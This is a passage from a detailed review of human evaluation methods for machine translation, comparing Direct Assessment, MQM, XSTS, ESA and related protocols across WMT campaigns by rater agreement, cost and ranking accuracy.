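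This reliability depends on having a reasonable number of rated segments. In simulations with only 20 segments and a correlation of 0.7, the standard version of the test found false differences 10–12% of the time instead of 5%. Another version estimates what chance alone would produce by randomly reversing the direction of the score differences. It kept the rate of false differences at about 5% but was less likely to detect real ones.

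## Comparisons with ranking, labelled scales and expert error marking

Repeating an evaluation can show whether DA gives the same ranking twice, but not whether the ranking is right. To test that, researchers compare DA with another protocol and must decide what counts as correct. The early comparison with WMT's rankings had no such standard. Most later studies used one, and their results depend heavily on which.

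### How experts mark errors

The most influential standard is MQM, which grew out of two EU research projects. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, adapted it for comparing machine translation systems. A professional translator reads a translated document beside its source, highlights each error and assigns it a category, such as mistranslation, omission or grammar. The translator also decides how serious it is. A *major* error could confuse or mislead a reader, a *minor* one is noticeable but leaves the meaning intact, and a *neutral* one is a matter of taste. Each error then costs a fixed number of points:

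| Error | Points |
|---|---|
| Segment too garbled to pick out separate errors | 25 |
| Any other major error | 5 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Any other minor error | 1 |
| Neutral | 0 |

A segment with a mistranslated word (major), a clumsy phrase (minor) and the wrong style of quotation mark (minor punctuation) scores 5 + 1 + 0.1, or 6.1. Lower scores are better. Translators mark at most five errors per segment, so the worst possible score is 25.

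The official MQM guidelines suggested 10 points for a major error. Freitag and colleagues tried values from 1 to 10 and settled on 5, which gave the best balance between stable rankings and clear differences between systems. This is a sensible way to choose a weight, but it doesn't show that readers mind one major error as much as five minor ones.

### Professionals re-rate WMT 2020

Freitag and colleagues applied MQM to ten sets of translations from WMT 2020 for each of two language pairs. Three of the English-to-German sets and two of the Chinese-to-English sets were human translations. The researchers also collected ratings on a scale from 0 to 6, with the labels that WMT later put on its slider for DA+SQM. That gave them four evaluations of the same material:

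| Evaluation | Raters | Ratings per segment |
|---|---|---|
| WMT's DA, English-to-German | 100 researchers and translators | 0.47 |
| WMT's DA, Chinese-to-English | 115 crowd workers | 0.86 |
| 0–6 scale, crowd | 276 (German) and 70 (English) crowd workers | 1 |
| 0–6 scale, professionals | 6 translators per language pair | 3 |
| MQM | 6 other translators per language pair | 3 |

All raters in the new evaluations saw the source and the whole document. WMT's English-to-German raters had also worked from the source, but its Chinese-to-English raters had seen a reference translation instead.

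WMT's ranking had a low correlation with the MQM ranking for English-to-German and a negative one for Chinese-to-English. The published rankings give the following values of Kendall's τ:

| Agreement with MQM (τ) | English-to-German, all 10 | English-to-German, 7 machine systems | Chinese-to-English, the 9 that WMT rated | Chinese-to-English, 8 machine systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT's DA | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
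| 0–6 scale, crowd | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| 0–6 scale, professionals | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The negative Chinese-to-English result depends on a single entry, the human translation. The Pearson correlation between DA and MQM quality is about −0.69 across all nine sets of scores, but about +0.28 without that entry. WMT's crowd workers ranked the human translation last of nine, but MQM raters put it well ahead of every machine, at 3.62 error points per segment against 5.03 for the best system. The crowd workers therefore ranked the machines poorly, though not backwards, and badly underrated the human translation.

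One possible reason is that the raters compared this translation with another human translation. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* had raised this possibility for WMT's 2019 German-to-English evaluation, where a second human translation could have lost points for differing from the reference. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the crowd workers who saw the Chinese source placed this translation only seventh of ten.

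For English-to-German, WMT's raters ranked the three human translations first, fourth and last, while under MQM they came first, second and third. The one WMT ranked last was a paraphrase in which linguists had reworded an existing reference as much as they could. Freitag and colleagues suspect that non-professionals prefer literal translations because they are easier to check. WMT's raters had no reference here, so reference bias can't explain the low score. Without the paraphrase, τ between the WMT and MQM rankings rises from 0.29 to 0.50.

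### Was it the protocol or the raters?

MQM differs from DA in both the task and the raters. Results from the professionals who used the 0–6 scale make it possible to separate the effects of these two differences, because they scored translations without marking errors. They ranked the systems almost exactly as the MQM raters did, although no rater took part in both evaluations. For ranking systems, it therefore made little difference whether professionals marked errors or gave a single score. Freitag and colleagues conclude that such scores are probably good enough for a campaign like WMT.

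For Chinese-to-English, professionals' ratings agreed with MQM far more closely than crowd workers' ratings on the same 0–6 scale (0.97 against 0.06). The crowd workers' average scores for the ten sets of translations all lay between 4.83 and 5.11, so their ratings hardly distinguished the sets. Expertise may not account for the entire gap, because the professionals gave three ratings per segment instead of one, and each of them rated all ten versions of the same documents. Toral and colleagues had recommended in 2018 that only professional translators rate translations.

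Lack of expertise is an unlikely reason for DA's poor English-to-German result, since crowd workers on the 0–6 scale reached 0.82, far above the 0.29 of WMT's researchers and translators. WMT had less than half a rating per segment, and its raters scored different documents for different systems, which makes averages less comparable. The labels on the 0–6 scale may also have helped. The study is strong evidence against WMT's 2020 rankings but much weaker evidence against the slider, because nobody gave professionals an unlabelled 0–100 slider.

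Error marking makes more difference for single segments, where the professionals' scores and the MQM scores had a τ of only about 0.5. Freitag and colleagues also argue that MQM separates close systems better. Their example is a pair of Chinese-to-English systems that differ by 0.04 points on the 0–6 scale and by 0.29 in the published MQM averages. However, the eight machine systems span 0.14 points on the 0–6 scale and 0.82 on MQM. Relative to these spans, MQM separates the pair only slightly better, with a gap of 35% compared with 29% on the 0–6 scale.

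A clearer benefit of MQM is that it identifies the types of error. English-to-German systems lost 4.3 times as many points as human translators for mistranslations, but only 0.4 times as many for adding content that was not in the source. Systems with similar totals could also have different strengths. Tohoku's output was unusually accurate, while eTranslation's was unusually fluent.

Accuracy errors alone produced almost the same ranking as the full MQM score, which gives some support to WMT's decision to drop DA's fluency question. This is partly because a major error counts five times as much as an ordinary minor one, and for English-to-German the translators classed 24% of accuracy errors as major but fewer than 2% of fluency errors.

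MQM is also expensive. The guidelines estimate about US$1 per segment for three raters, or 33 cents per rating. Freitag and colleagues calculated that a smaller evaluation would need 951 ratings per system for English-to-German, and 3,720 for Chinese-to-English, to produce a ranking with an average τ of 0.9 against the full one. Those ratings would cost roughly US$320 and US$1,240 per system. DA's designers quoted US$40 per system, though at wages of little more than a dollar an hour.

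### Metrics against crowd workers

The new ratings also changed which automatic metrics looked good. Freitag and colleagues compared the metrics from WMT 2020 with both sets of human scores, using only the machine systems:

| Average τ across metrics | English-to-German | Chinese-to-English |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with WMT's DA | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Compared with MQM | 0.64 | 0.44 |

WMT's own DA scores agree with MQM at 0.33 and 0.29. The average metric agreed with the experts more closely than this official human evaluation did, as did almost every individual metric. Anyone who had used DA to choose a metric would have underestimated most of them and ranked them in a completely different order than with MQM.

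With only seven or eight systems, each τ is imprecise, and the average Chinese-to-English correlation with MQM was not statistically significant. When human translations were included, the metrics' average agreement with MQM fell to 0.12 for English-to-German and 0.16 for Chinese-to-English, because the metrics too failed to score the better human translations above the machine translations.

The metrics task changed its standard soon afterwards. In 2021, the organisers collected their own MQM ratings from experts, as Freitag, Rei and colleagues explain in *Results of the WMT21 Metrics Shared Task*.

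### A labelled scale for meaning

Meta had a different problem. It wanted to know whether its translation into, say, Zulu was good enough to release, and a score of 70 from a Zulu rater may not mean the same as a 70 from a Spanish one. Licht, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs*, proposed a scale called XSTS, on which a bilingual rater judges only how closely two texts match in meaning:

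| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Few shared details, perhaps different topics |
| 2 | Some shared details, but something important differs |
| 3 | Mostly equivalent, apart from unimportant details |
| 4 | Paraphrases with nearly the same meaning |
| 5 | Same meaning, style and emphasis |

The pair "James voted for Biden" and "Biden voted for James" gets a 2, despite having the same words. Clumsy wording does not lower the score, because much of the material was social media text that was already clumsy.

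Licht and colleagues tested the scale on 250 social media sentences, translating between English and six other languages in both directions. Professional translators rated three machine translations and one human translation of each sentence. There was no standard of correctness, so the researchers looked first at agreement among three raters, using Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two people:

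| Average kappa | Into English | Out of English | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Direct Assessment" | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| XSTS | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.55 |

We can learn very little from these figures about DA as its designers defined it, because the "Direct Assessment" here used a five-point scale, not a 0–100 slider. The XSTS scale in this test had four points because the researchers had merged the top two. If raters often hesitate between a 4 and a 5, merging them will raise agreement by itself, although Licht and colleagues report that a later study with all five points confirmed the findings.

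The results behind these averages were also erratic. XSTS had the higher kappa in only seven of the twelve translation directions. For Indonesian, its kappa was 0.12 into English and 0.99 out of English, compared with 0.50 and 0.35 for the other scale. The scale alone could hardly explain such a large difference between directions, so small samples or the particular raters probably had a large influence.

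Another condition in the same study shows why agreement between raters is a poor substitute for a standard. Raters used the XSTS labels to compare an English output with an English reference, much as in the original DA. Agreement was higher than with any other method for translation into English, with a kappa of 0.54. But with samples of this size, the scores did not reliably separate the human translation from the better machine translation, while those from XSTS and the five-point scale did.

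#### A shared set of examples

XSTS's other innovation was a calibration set of 1,000 pairs of English texts, each consisting of a machine translation and a reference. Since every rater in the project knew English, raters working on different languages could all score the same pairs. If the agreed average for the set is 3.0 and a rater's average is 3.2, the researchers subtract 0.2 from that rater's other scores. WMT's 2022 calibration sets each work only within one language pair.

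In a second study with 14 languages, Licht and colleagues made this adjustment for each language pair. The Hindi-to-English average fell from 4.94 to 4.64, while Portuguese-to-English rose from 4.61 to 4.65 and overtook it. They had expected Portuguese to do better because it is closer to English and their system had far more Portuguese training data. Across both directions, the correlation between human scores and a version of BLEU rose from 0.797 to 0.854.

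Both checks are weak. The researchers judged the adjustment by their own expectations and by a metric they call "notoriously meaningless". They also had to assume that someone who is lenient when comparing two English texts is equally lenient when comparing English with Hindi.

*Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) points out that scores from separate campaigns are still not on a common scale. To compare a new model fairly with older ones, researchers have to pay people to rate the older ones again.

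### Rating several outputs together

DA shows one output at a time so that others can't affect its score. Sakaguchi and Van Durme (2018), in *Efficient Online Scalar Annotation with Bounded Support*, tested whether this wastes useful information. They compared DA with two other methods on Mechanical Turk. In the ranking method, workers ordered five items and a model turned the resulting pairwise comparisons into scores. Sakaguchi and Van Durme's own hybrid, EASL, showed five items together but had workers score each one.

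EASL treats an item's true score as uncertain and represents it with two numbers, α and β, which both start at 1. After each rating s, on a scale from 0 to 1, the model adds s to α and 1 − s to β. Its estimate is

(α − 1) / (α + β − 2)

If an item gets ratings of 0.8 and 0.6, α becomes 2.4 and β becomes 1.6, so the estimate is 1.4/2, or 0.7. With these starting values, the estimate is always the average of the ratings. Any advantage over DA must therefore come from how EASL chooses and groups the items workers see. It selects the items with the least certain estimates and tends to show each one beside others with similar scores, where a direct comparison is most informative.

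In the first test, workers judged how common 150 English verbs were, and the researchers compared the answers with an objective standard, the verbs' counts in a large collection of texts. Two rounds of EASL were about as accurate as three DA ratings per verb. In the second test, workers placed 150 political statements between "very conservative" and "very liberal", and the researchers compared the answers with earlier human ratings. Four rounds of EASL matched six DA ratings.

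Ranking was also more efficient than DA, but it squeezed the scores towards the middle:

| Statement (0 = very conservative, 100 = very liberal) | Standard | DA | Ranking | EASL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the republicans are useless" | 100 | 91.7 | 75.8 | 91.9 |
| "hillary will win" | 78.6 | 86.3 | 72.9 | 86.4 |
| "democrats are corrupt" | 0 | 7.1 | 29.9 | 7.4 |

Comparisons show which of two statements is more liberal, but not how close either is to the end of the scale. If every statement in the set had been liberal, ranking would still have spread them out from top to bottom. DA and EASL avoid this problem because workers give each statement a score.

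In the third test, workers rated ten German-to-English systems from WMT 2016. EASL needed fewer ratings than DA to get close to WMT's own DA ranking, which served as the correct answer. That standard should have favoured DA, so EASL's success is more convincing than it would be against a neutral one. Sakaguchi and Van Durme did not include the ranking method in this test, so it can't show whether ranking or DA is better for evaluating translation.

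EASL's screens showed five systems' outputs for the same sentence, which removes differences in sentence difficulty from the comparison, much as Microsoft's paired tests do. This may explain much of the gain. The researchers measured the number of ratings rather than the time they took, so the saving in working time could be smaller or larger.

#### Pairs with explicit criteria

Interest in ranking has returned as translations have become harder to tell apart. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *FiRE*, had three people compare two Chinese translations at a time and choose the better one, or declare a tie, for faithfulness, fluency and consistency of style. The raters also made an overall choice. The researchers collected 1,600 pairs for each of two source languages:

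| Fleiss' kappa | English-to-Chinese | Russian-to-Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Fluency | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Consistency of style | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Overall | 0.66 | 0.75 |

These values are much higher than the 0.26 to 0.40 for WMT's rankings between 2011 and 2014. The researchers believe that people agree more because choosing between two texts by an explicit criterion is simpler than giving an absolute score. The study did not test this, since none of its human raters gave absolute scores. The raters had also practised in several pilot rounds, and one of the six systems was clearly weaker than the rest, which makes some pairs easy to judge.

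The criteria may not have mattered much, since raters agreed about as well on the overall choice as on faithfulness. Comparing pairs also requires many judgments, the same problem that led WMT away from ranking, since even six systems form 15 pairs.

Most of *FiRE* is about language models as judges. For English-to-Chinese, the models changed more than 30% of their judgments on individual criteria when the researchers swapped the order of the two translations. Rating one translation at a time avoids this problem.

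### Whoever resembles the standard wins

MQM has become the usual standard for evaluating metrics, and Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025), in *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, used it to evaluate human raters as well. They treated one set of MQM ratings as correct and ranked all other evaluators against it, including other MQM raters, DA+SQM raters and dozens of metrics. No rater contributed to both sides of a comparison. They excluded the crowd workers' DA ratings from 2020 because they wanted only ratings by professionals.

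Their measure for system rankings, *Soft Pairwise Accuracy*, rewards an evaluator for being as confident as the standard about each pair of systems. If the p-value for "A is better than B" is 0.02 according to the standard and 0.30 according to the evaluator, that pair counts as 1 − 0.28, or 0.72. The final score is the average over all pairs, here as a percentage:

| Test set | Other MQM raters | DA+SQM | Best metric | BLEU |
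|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-to-German, 2022 | 92.6–94.5 | 66.6 | 94.9 | 65.0 |
| English-to-Chinese, 2022 | 80.8–87.2 | 83.0 | 87.7 | 67.3 |
| English-to-German, 2023 | 88.9–93.5 | 91.2 | 94.5 | 88.0 |
| Chinese-to-English, 2023 | 95.2–95.5 | 86.3 | 93.2 | 80.9 |

DA+SQM was about as good as some of the MQM raters on two of the four test sets, clearly worse on one, and little better than BLEU on another. The 2023 English-to-German figures are unreliable because only 145 segments had ratings from everyone.

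Agreement between raters on single segments can also be a poor guide to how well a method ranks systems. In WMT's 2022 calibration sets, raters agreed least for English-to-Chinese and English-to-German, yet DA+SQM ranked the English-to-Chinese systems well and the English-to-German systems badly.

On single translations, DA+SQM did much worse than nearly all the other MQM raters, although one set of MQM ratings for English-to-German in 2023 did just as badly. It also did worse than BLEU in three of the four test sets. But when Proietti and colleagues reversed the roles on 376 English-to-German segments and took DA+SQM as correct, the MQM raters fell below BLEU instead:

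| Share of pairs judged as the standard does | MQM as the standard | DA+SQM as the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Other MQM raters | 56.6–60.0% | 42.2–48.9% |
| DA+SQM | 43.7% | – |
| GEMBA-MQM | 59.2% | 43.1% |
| COMET | 55.7% | 58.4% |
| BLEU | 49.2% | 53.6% |

GEMBA-MQM, which has a language model mark errors in the MQM style, agreed well with MQM ratings but poorly with DA+SQM ratings. COMET, trained on DA scores, agreed slightly better with DA+SQM than with MQM. The two human protocols disagree about single translations, so how accurate a metric appears depends on which protocol is used as the standard.

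Ties are part of the reason. Two translations without errors both score 0 under MQM, while a slider rater might give them 92 and 95. The measure can count an evaluator's close scores as ties, so slider scores can be adjusted to fit a standard with many ties. But it has no basis for ranking two translations that both score 0, so MQM scores can't be adjusted to fit a standard with few ties.

Proietti and colleagues therefore warn that a metric can beat human raters by matching the scoring habits of one protocol, or even of particular raters, without evaluating translations any better. The same warning applies to DA's low scores in such comparisons. Freitag and colleagues' evidence is less vulnerable to this problem, because professionals who used a simple scale and marked no errors still produced the MQM ranking.

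The test sets may also have become too easy. On 2024 English-to-Spanish data, a metric that judged only the fluency of the output ranked systems about as well as human raters who used ESA. Proietti and colleagues recommend harder test sets. The *Last Translation Benchmark* also takes this approach, with 3,456 inputs that most leading models fail on, each with specific pass-or-fail rules. For example, a Czech translation of "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record" fails if it uses the feminine word for "nurse". A language model can check such a rule even if it would have made the mistake itself. However, Zouhar and colleagues acknowledge that the rules cover only the chosen difficulty, so the pass rate doesn't measure how good a system's ordinary translations are.

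## Adding error marking to the slider

By 2023, WMT's organisers could choose between DA+SQM, which was cheap, and MQM, which was more detailed. DA+SQM needed many ratings to separate close systems. MQM could cost up to ten times as much per segment and required trained experts, who are hard to find for many languages. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) proposed a compromise called ESA, in which raters mark errors and then move the slider, but don't sort the errors into types. WMT made ESA its main method in 2024.

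### Mark the errors, then give a score

The rater sees a whole document in segments, with the source beside the translation, and highlights every error and marks it as minor or major, much as in MQM. If the translation leaves something out, the rater highlights the word "missing", which the software adds to the end of each segment.

The rater then scores the segment from 0 to 100 on a slider with labels at 0, 33, 66 and 100, much like those of DA+SQM. A tutorial shows how errors and scores should correspond. For a German sentence meaning "The dog ran outside", the translation "The dog walked outside" has a minor error and should get 80. "The dog stayed inside" has a major error and should get 20. Raters must complete every example correctly before starting work.

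Kocmi and colleagues rank the systems by slider score and use the marked errors mainly to make raters think before they score. MQM instead adds up the errors, but its totals grow with the length of the text. Two major errors subtract 10 points, so a text twice as long with the same error rate loses 20, although it is no worse. A total can also count one mistake twice, because raters may mark it in two places. In a German translation of "I've entered the burrata dimension", a single wrong verb spoiled two separate words, and the rater marked both and gave the translation a slider score of 70.

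Each rater both marked errors and gave a score, so the researchers could work out how much each kind of error mattered to the raters. Counting a major error as 4.8 minor ones gave the closest match to the slider scores. This is good support for MQM's five-to-one ratio, which Freitag and colleagues had chosen for its effect on system rankings.

### The first test

Kocmi and colleagues tested ESA on 13 English-to-German translations from WMT 2023, 12 by machines and one by a person. They ran ESA twice, first with 8 bilingual raters and then with 10 translators, and had 10 experienced MQM raters repeat the MQM evaluation. They treated WMT's original MQM ratings as the correct answer. They kept only the segments that all the evaluations shared, which left 2,027 ratings per method, or about 156 for each translation.

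Thirteen translations form 78 pairs. ESA and the new MQM evaluation each put 74 of them (94.9%) in the same order as the original MQM ratings. DA+SQM did clearly worse and put the human translation in the second cluster, while the original MQM ratings put it alone at the top.

This is good evidence that ESA can replace MQM for ranking systems, especially since the choice of standard favoured MQM. The evidence that error marking improves the slider is weaker. The DA+SQM scores came from different raters in WMT's own campaign, so the test can't separate the effect of marking errors from the effect of changing raters. Close pairs may also explain much of DA+SQM's deficit. Proietti and colleagues' measure gives partial credit for close pairs, and it placed DA+SQM within the range of the MQM raters on part of the same test set.

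On single segments, DA+SQM agreed with the original MQM scores slightly better than the new MQM ratings did:

| Kendall's τ with the original MQM scores | From the slider | From marked errors |
|---|---|---|
| ESA, bilingual raters | 0.227 | 0.170 |
| ESA, translators | 0.250 | 0.236 |
| DA+SQM | 0.209 | – |
| MQM, new raters | – | 0.189 |

These correlations are all low, and the gap between ESA and DA+SQM is small. Within ESA, the slider did better than the marked errors both times, which supports using the slider for the ranking.

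Among the ESA raters, the translators marked more errors per segment than the bilingual raters (1.00 against 0.45), but they also gave higher scores on average (84.5 against 81.8). The original MQM raters had marked 3.37 errors per segment in the same material. The number of errors people mark evidently depends a great deal on who they are and how WMT or the researchers instructed them.

#### Agreement

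Two months later, the ESA and MQM raters repeated their work:

| | ESA | MQM |
|---|---|---|
| Within a rater, Kendall's τ | 0.149 | 0.207 |
| Within a rater, Pearson | 0.403 | 0.189 |
| Between raters, Kendall's τ | 0.254 | 0.116 |
| Between raters, Pearson | 0.482 | 0.281 |

Kocmi and colleagues write that ESA had the higher agreement on every measure, but in their table it did not have the higher Kendall's τ within a rater. The ESA figures also show raters agreeing more with a different group of people than with themselves. This is hard to explain, so the within-rater results deserve little weight.

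The comparison of rater agreement was not quite fair to MQM. The two ESA groups used the same software and saw the documents in the same order, while the two MQM groups differed in both. The researchers could not rerun DA+SQM, so the experiment doesn't show whether marking errors makes slider raters agree more.

#### Attention checks

The researchers also hid damaged copies of translations among the segments. They replaced part of each copy with random words, so "He postponed the meeting again yesterday" could become "He postponed the meeting squirrels tense".

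| | ESA | MQM |
|---|---|---|
| Original scored better than the damaged copy | 86% | 78% |
| Rater marked the damage | 56% | 76% |

An MQM score can fall only if the rater marks something, so its two figures are close. ESA raters lowered the score without marking the damage in at least 30% of cases. This does little harm to an ESA ranking, because the slider score still reflects the problem. But it suggests that raters often skip the marking step, which is supposed to make their scores more dependable. In 14% of cases, a run of random words did not lower the score.

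#### Time and cost

The average rater's median time per segment was 34 seconds for ESA and 49 for MQM, or about 32% less for ESA. Pooling all the segments gives medians of 29 and 38 seconds, or 23% less. The MQM experts also earned twice the hourly wage, so by the first pair of figures ESA costs about 35% as much per segment as MQM. The researchers had no times for DA+SQM, so they could not calculate how much time marking errors adds to using the slider alone.

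### ESA at WMT 2025

*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes a campaign covering 16 language pairs, 14 with ESA and two with MQM. It departed from the original DA in several ways. The organisers ranked systems by the plain average of the scores and used the paired signed-rank test, as Microsoft had done. They dropped hidden quality-control items, which they considered expensive and unreliable. Instead, every rater for a language pair completed the same control task once, so the organisers could compare raters directly. Two people rated each segment.

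They also selected for rating the half of the texts in the test set on which the systems' translations differed most. Near-identical translations would have taken just as long to rate and provided little evidence about which system was better.

Agreement on the control tasks varied enormously:

| English to | Raters | Seconds per segment | Correlation between raters | Lowest and highest average score |
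|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic | 3 | 40.3 | 0.96 | 0.9–78.5 |
| Bhojpuri | 4 | 96.8 | 0.85 | 1.7–94.9 |
| Icelandic | 5 | 62.0 | 0.69 | 10.5–87.5 |
| Ukrainian | 2 | 23.0 | 0.64 | 79.8–90.3 |
| Japanese | 40 | 89.2 | 0.28 | 67.8–89.2 |
| Chinese | 39 | 96.2 | 0.23 | 70.5–88.4 |
| Maasai | 4 | 56.9 | 0.17 | 0.5–9.8 |

The organisers found that neither speed nor the number of marked errors predicted agreement. The spread in translation quality seems to explain more of the variation in agreement. Many systems tended to produce Modern Standard Arabic when asked for Egyptian Arabic, and raters can easily agree that a translation is in the wrong variety. The Chinese translations were mostly good, so raters had few clear differences to agree on, as with close systems in WMT's old rankings.

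Ukrainian is an exception, but its raters worked worryingly fast. They took 0.3 seconds per source word, which is roughly an ordinary pace for reading one text, but they had to read both the source and the translation and mark the errors. The Maasai scores are also hard to interpret, because even the human translation averaged only 9.6 out of 100, slightly below the best machine translation, and the raters barely agreed with one another.

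#### Human translations below the machines

Human translations reached the top cluster in only 6 of the 15 language pairs that included them, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached it in 14 of 16. For English-to-Russian, the human translation averaged 70.5 and Gemini averaged 83.4.

The organisers note that the human translations were professional but contained errors, and that raters' style preferences could also be a factor. The choice of protocol may matter too, since human translations were in the top cluster for both MQM pairs but only 4 of the 13 ESA pairs. Two pairs are too few to establish a difference, but Freitag and colleagues found the same pattern in the 2020 data.

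The result also weakens one argument for ESA. Kocmi and colleagues assumed that a human reference should be the best translation, so they saw it as a weakness of DA+SQM that human translations came first in only 2 of 8 language pairs in 2023. ESA did little better by that measure in 2025. Machine translation improved in between, so the assumption may no longer be true.

#### Metrics that chose the contestants

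Raters could not cover every entry, so the organisers used automatic metrics to choose about 18 systems per language pair. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first on the metrics in every pair but one. Its developers had used two metrics as a training signal, one of the same kind as the organisers' and one closely related. For English-to-Japanese, human raters placed it between eighth and twelfth. The metrics could therefore have excluded good systems that their developers had not optimised for metrics.

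### Several translations side by side

DA's designers showed raters one output at a time, left the slider almost unlabelled and didn't let anyone go back. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, reversed all three choices:

| | Original DA | ESA | Contrastive ESA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translations on screen | One | One | Several, ideally three |
| Labels | Only at the ends | At 0, 33, 66 and 100 | Five described bands |
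| Possible scores | About 100 positions | 0 to 100 | Steps of 5 |
| Return to earlier screens | No | No | Yes |
| Error marking | No | Yes | Yes |

The bands describe meaning, naturalness and the editing a translation needs. A score from 65 to 80, for example, means the translation has minor inaccuracies and needs light proofreading. Raters still give each translation an absolute score, so the organisers can average the scores and don't need a model to turn comparisons into a ranking. Sakaguchi and Van Durme's EASL worked in much the same way, but without error marking.

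When raters see several translations of the same source together instead of in isolation, they have to read the source only once, and an error they notice in one translation may help them find it in the next. If they can go back, they can also correct earlier scores after discovering a recurring mistake halfway through.

#### What the experiments found

Professional translators rated English-to-Japanese translations of 97 segments from WMT 2025. There were nine machine translations and one human translation, plus two duplicates for checking consistency. Zouhar and colleagues varied only the number of translations on the screen, and every version used the new labels. The last column here is the difference between the highest and lowest of the ten published averages:

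| On screen | Seconds per segment | Gap between raters | Gap within a rater | Errors marked | Best minus worst translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 9.7 | 1.9 | 22.4 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 14.1 | 1.3 | 17.5 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 10.5 | 1.5 | 18.7 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 | 8.4 | 1.6 | 16.5 |

With three translations on the screen, raters worked 31% faster, and two raters' scores for the same translation differed by 17.0 points instead of 20.0. Raters did not become more consistent with themselves, as their two scores for a duplicate differed by 10.5 points instead of 9.7, which is well within the margin of error. With two translations on the screen, they became noticeably less consistent with themselves.

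Raters may have saved some of the time by working less thoroughly. They marked fewer errors when they saw translations together, but they should have marked more if seeing them together helped them find errors. The time per marked error fell only from 40.5 to 35.3 seconds, so about two-thirds of the saving corresponds to the drop in errors marked.

The smaller gap between raters is also less of an improvement than it seems. With three translations on screen, the gap shrank by 15%, but the distance between the best and worst translations shrank by 17%. Raters disagreed by fewer points mainly because all the scores moved closer together. Similarly, scores differed by an average of 12.9 points for translations on the same screen and 17.8 for translations on different screens. Zouhar and colleagues see this as better calibration, but raters may just give neighbouring translations similar scores.

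The most important test for ranking is whether a subset of the data gives the same order as all of it. On this test, the average Kendall's τ rose only slightly, from 0.802 to 0.813. The stronger argument for three translations is therefore that raters get through more work in the same time, while the ranking is at least as stable.

A smaller experiment with four translations compared ordinary ESA with the new version, showing one translation at a time in both. The new labels, steps and tutorial reduced the gap between raters from 15.9 to 13.4 points, but raised the time per segment from 151 to 167 seconds. The stability of the ranking was practically the same, at 0.964 and 0.962. Raters liked the changes, and scored the labelled scale 4.2 out of 5 and the old one 3.5.

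#### Do neighbours affect the score?

Zouhar and colleagues tested whether a translation's score is biased by the others shown with it, as DA's designers had worried. Each translation appeared beside different competitors, so they could compare its scores when the competitors were strong and when they were weak. Stronger competitors lowered a translation's score by 0.2 to 1.4 points, depending on how many translations were on the screen and how the researchers measured strength. The translation's position on the screen made little difference.

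An effect of that size can't move a bad system above a good one, but it could matter for close systems, such as the top two in the three-translation version, which were 0.6 points apart. Choosing neighbours at random spreads the effect evenly in the long run, but chance can still favour one system in a small evaluation.

### WMT 2026

WMT (2026) announced contrastive human evaluation as one of the year's largest changes. The organisers also planned to have people rate every submitted system, apart from obviously broken ones, instead of letting metrics choose which systems to rate. To make that affordable, they proposed *dynamic sampling*, which usually means choosing what to rate next based on the results so far. Machine Translate's *WMT26*, a programme of the conference, lists the official findings paper as *Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale*. For the separate competition between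 automatic metrics, WMT (2026) used the error markings from the contrastive ESA ratings as the correct answers.

The original form of DA could not have been used for much of this campaign. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) explains that ten language pairs had no human reference. For most documents, raters judged the translation against a video or a screenshot rather than text alone.

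Kanojia and colleagues tried to replace the missing references with machine translations selected using metrics. The metrics sometimes gave the highest scores to fluent text in the wrong language. Of the 198 translations first selected for Kazakh, 54 were in another language, nearly always Russian. The researchers fixed this and entered their selections in the competition. In the human evaluation, the entry matched the strongest systems when it had kept a translation from a leading model, but otherwise scored up to 17 ESA points lower. So the organisers' decision to rely less on metrics looks sensible.

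### The same protocol with better-qualified raters

Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, re-evaluated English-to-Russian translations from WMT 2024 to see what more careful raters would find. They chose the human translation and seven leading systems, with 497 segments from each. One group of raters used ESA. They were native Russian speakers who had passed an advanced English test, but they didn't need a translation degree. The second group, 13 professional translators selected through tests and interviews, used the researchers' own protocol, RATE, which has ten main error types, five severity levels, and separate 0-to-100 scores for accuracy and fluency.

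| | WMT's ESA | New ESA | RATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per segment | 34 seconds | 2.46 minutes | 6.31 minutes |
| Errors marked per segment | 0.65 | 3.34 | 4.66 |
| Clusters among eight translations | 2 | 6 | 7 |

The new ESA raters, who were professionals, marked five times as many errors as WMT's raters. They caught 90% of the errors that WMT's raters had marked, while WMT's raters had caught only 21% of the errors the professionals marked. Popov and colleagues conclude that choosing the right raters may matter more than choosing the right protocol. This agrees with Freitag and colleagues' results for professionals who used a simple scale.

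However, the experiment changed more than the raters. The new raters saw all eight translations of a segment together, and their instructions included examples of errors specific to Russian. The 34-second figure may also not describe WMT's Russian raters. It equals the time from the English-to-German test of ESA, which Popov and colleagues cite, and they do not break it down by type of text as they do for their own raters.

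The numbers of clusters are also surprisingly high. RATE's seven clusters require six dividing lines between eight translations, so at least one line separates neighbours whose scores differ by 0.22 points or less. With six clusters, the new ESA evaluation separated at least one pair no more than 0.57 points apart. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 15 points, two averages would normally have to differ by about 1.6 points for the difference to be significant with this many ratings. The rank-sum test can occasionally detect a difference that barely affects the averages, but the cluster counts probably make both evaluations look more precise than they are.

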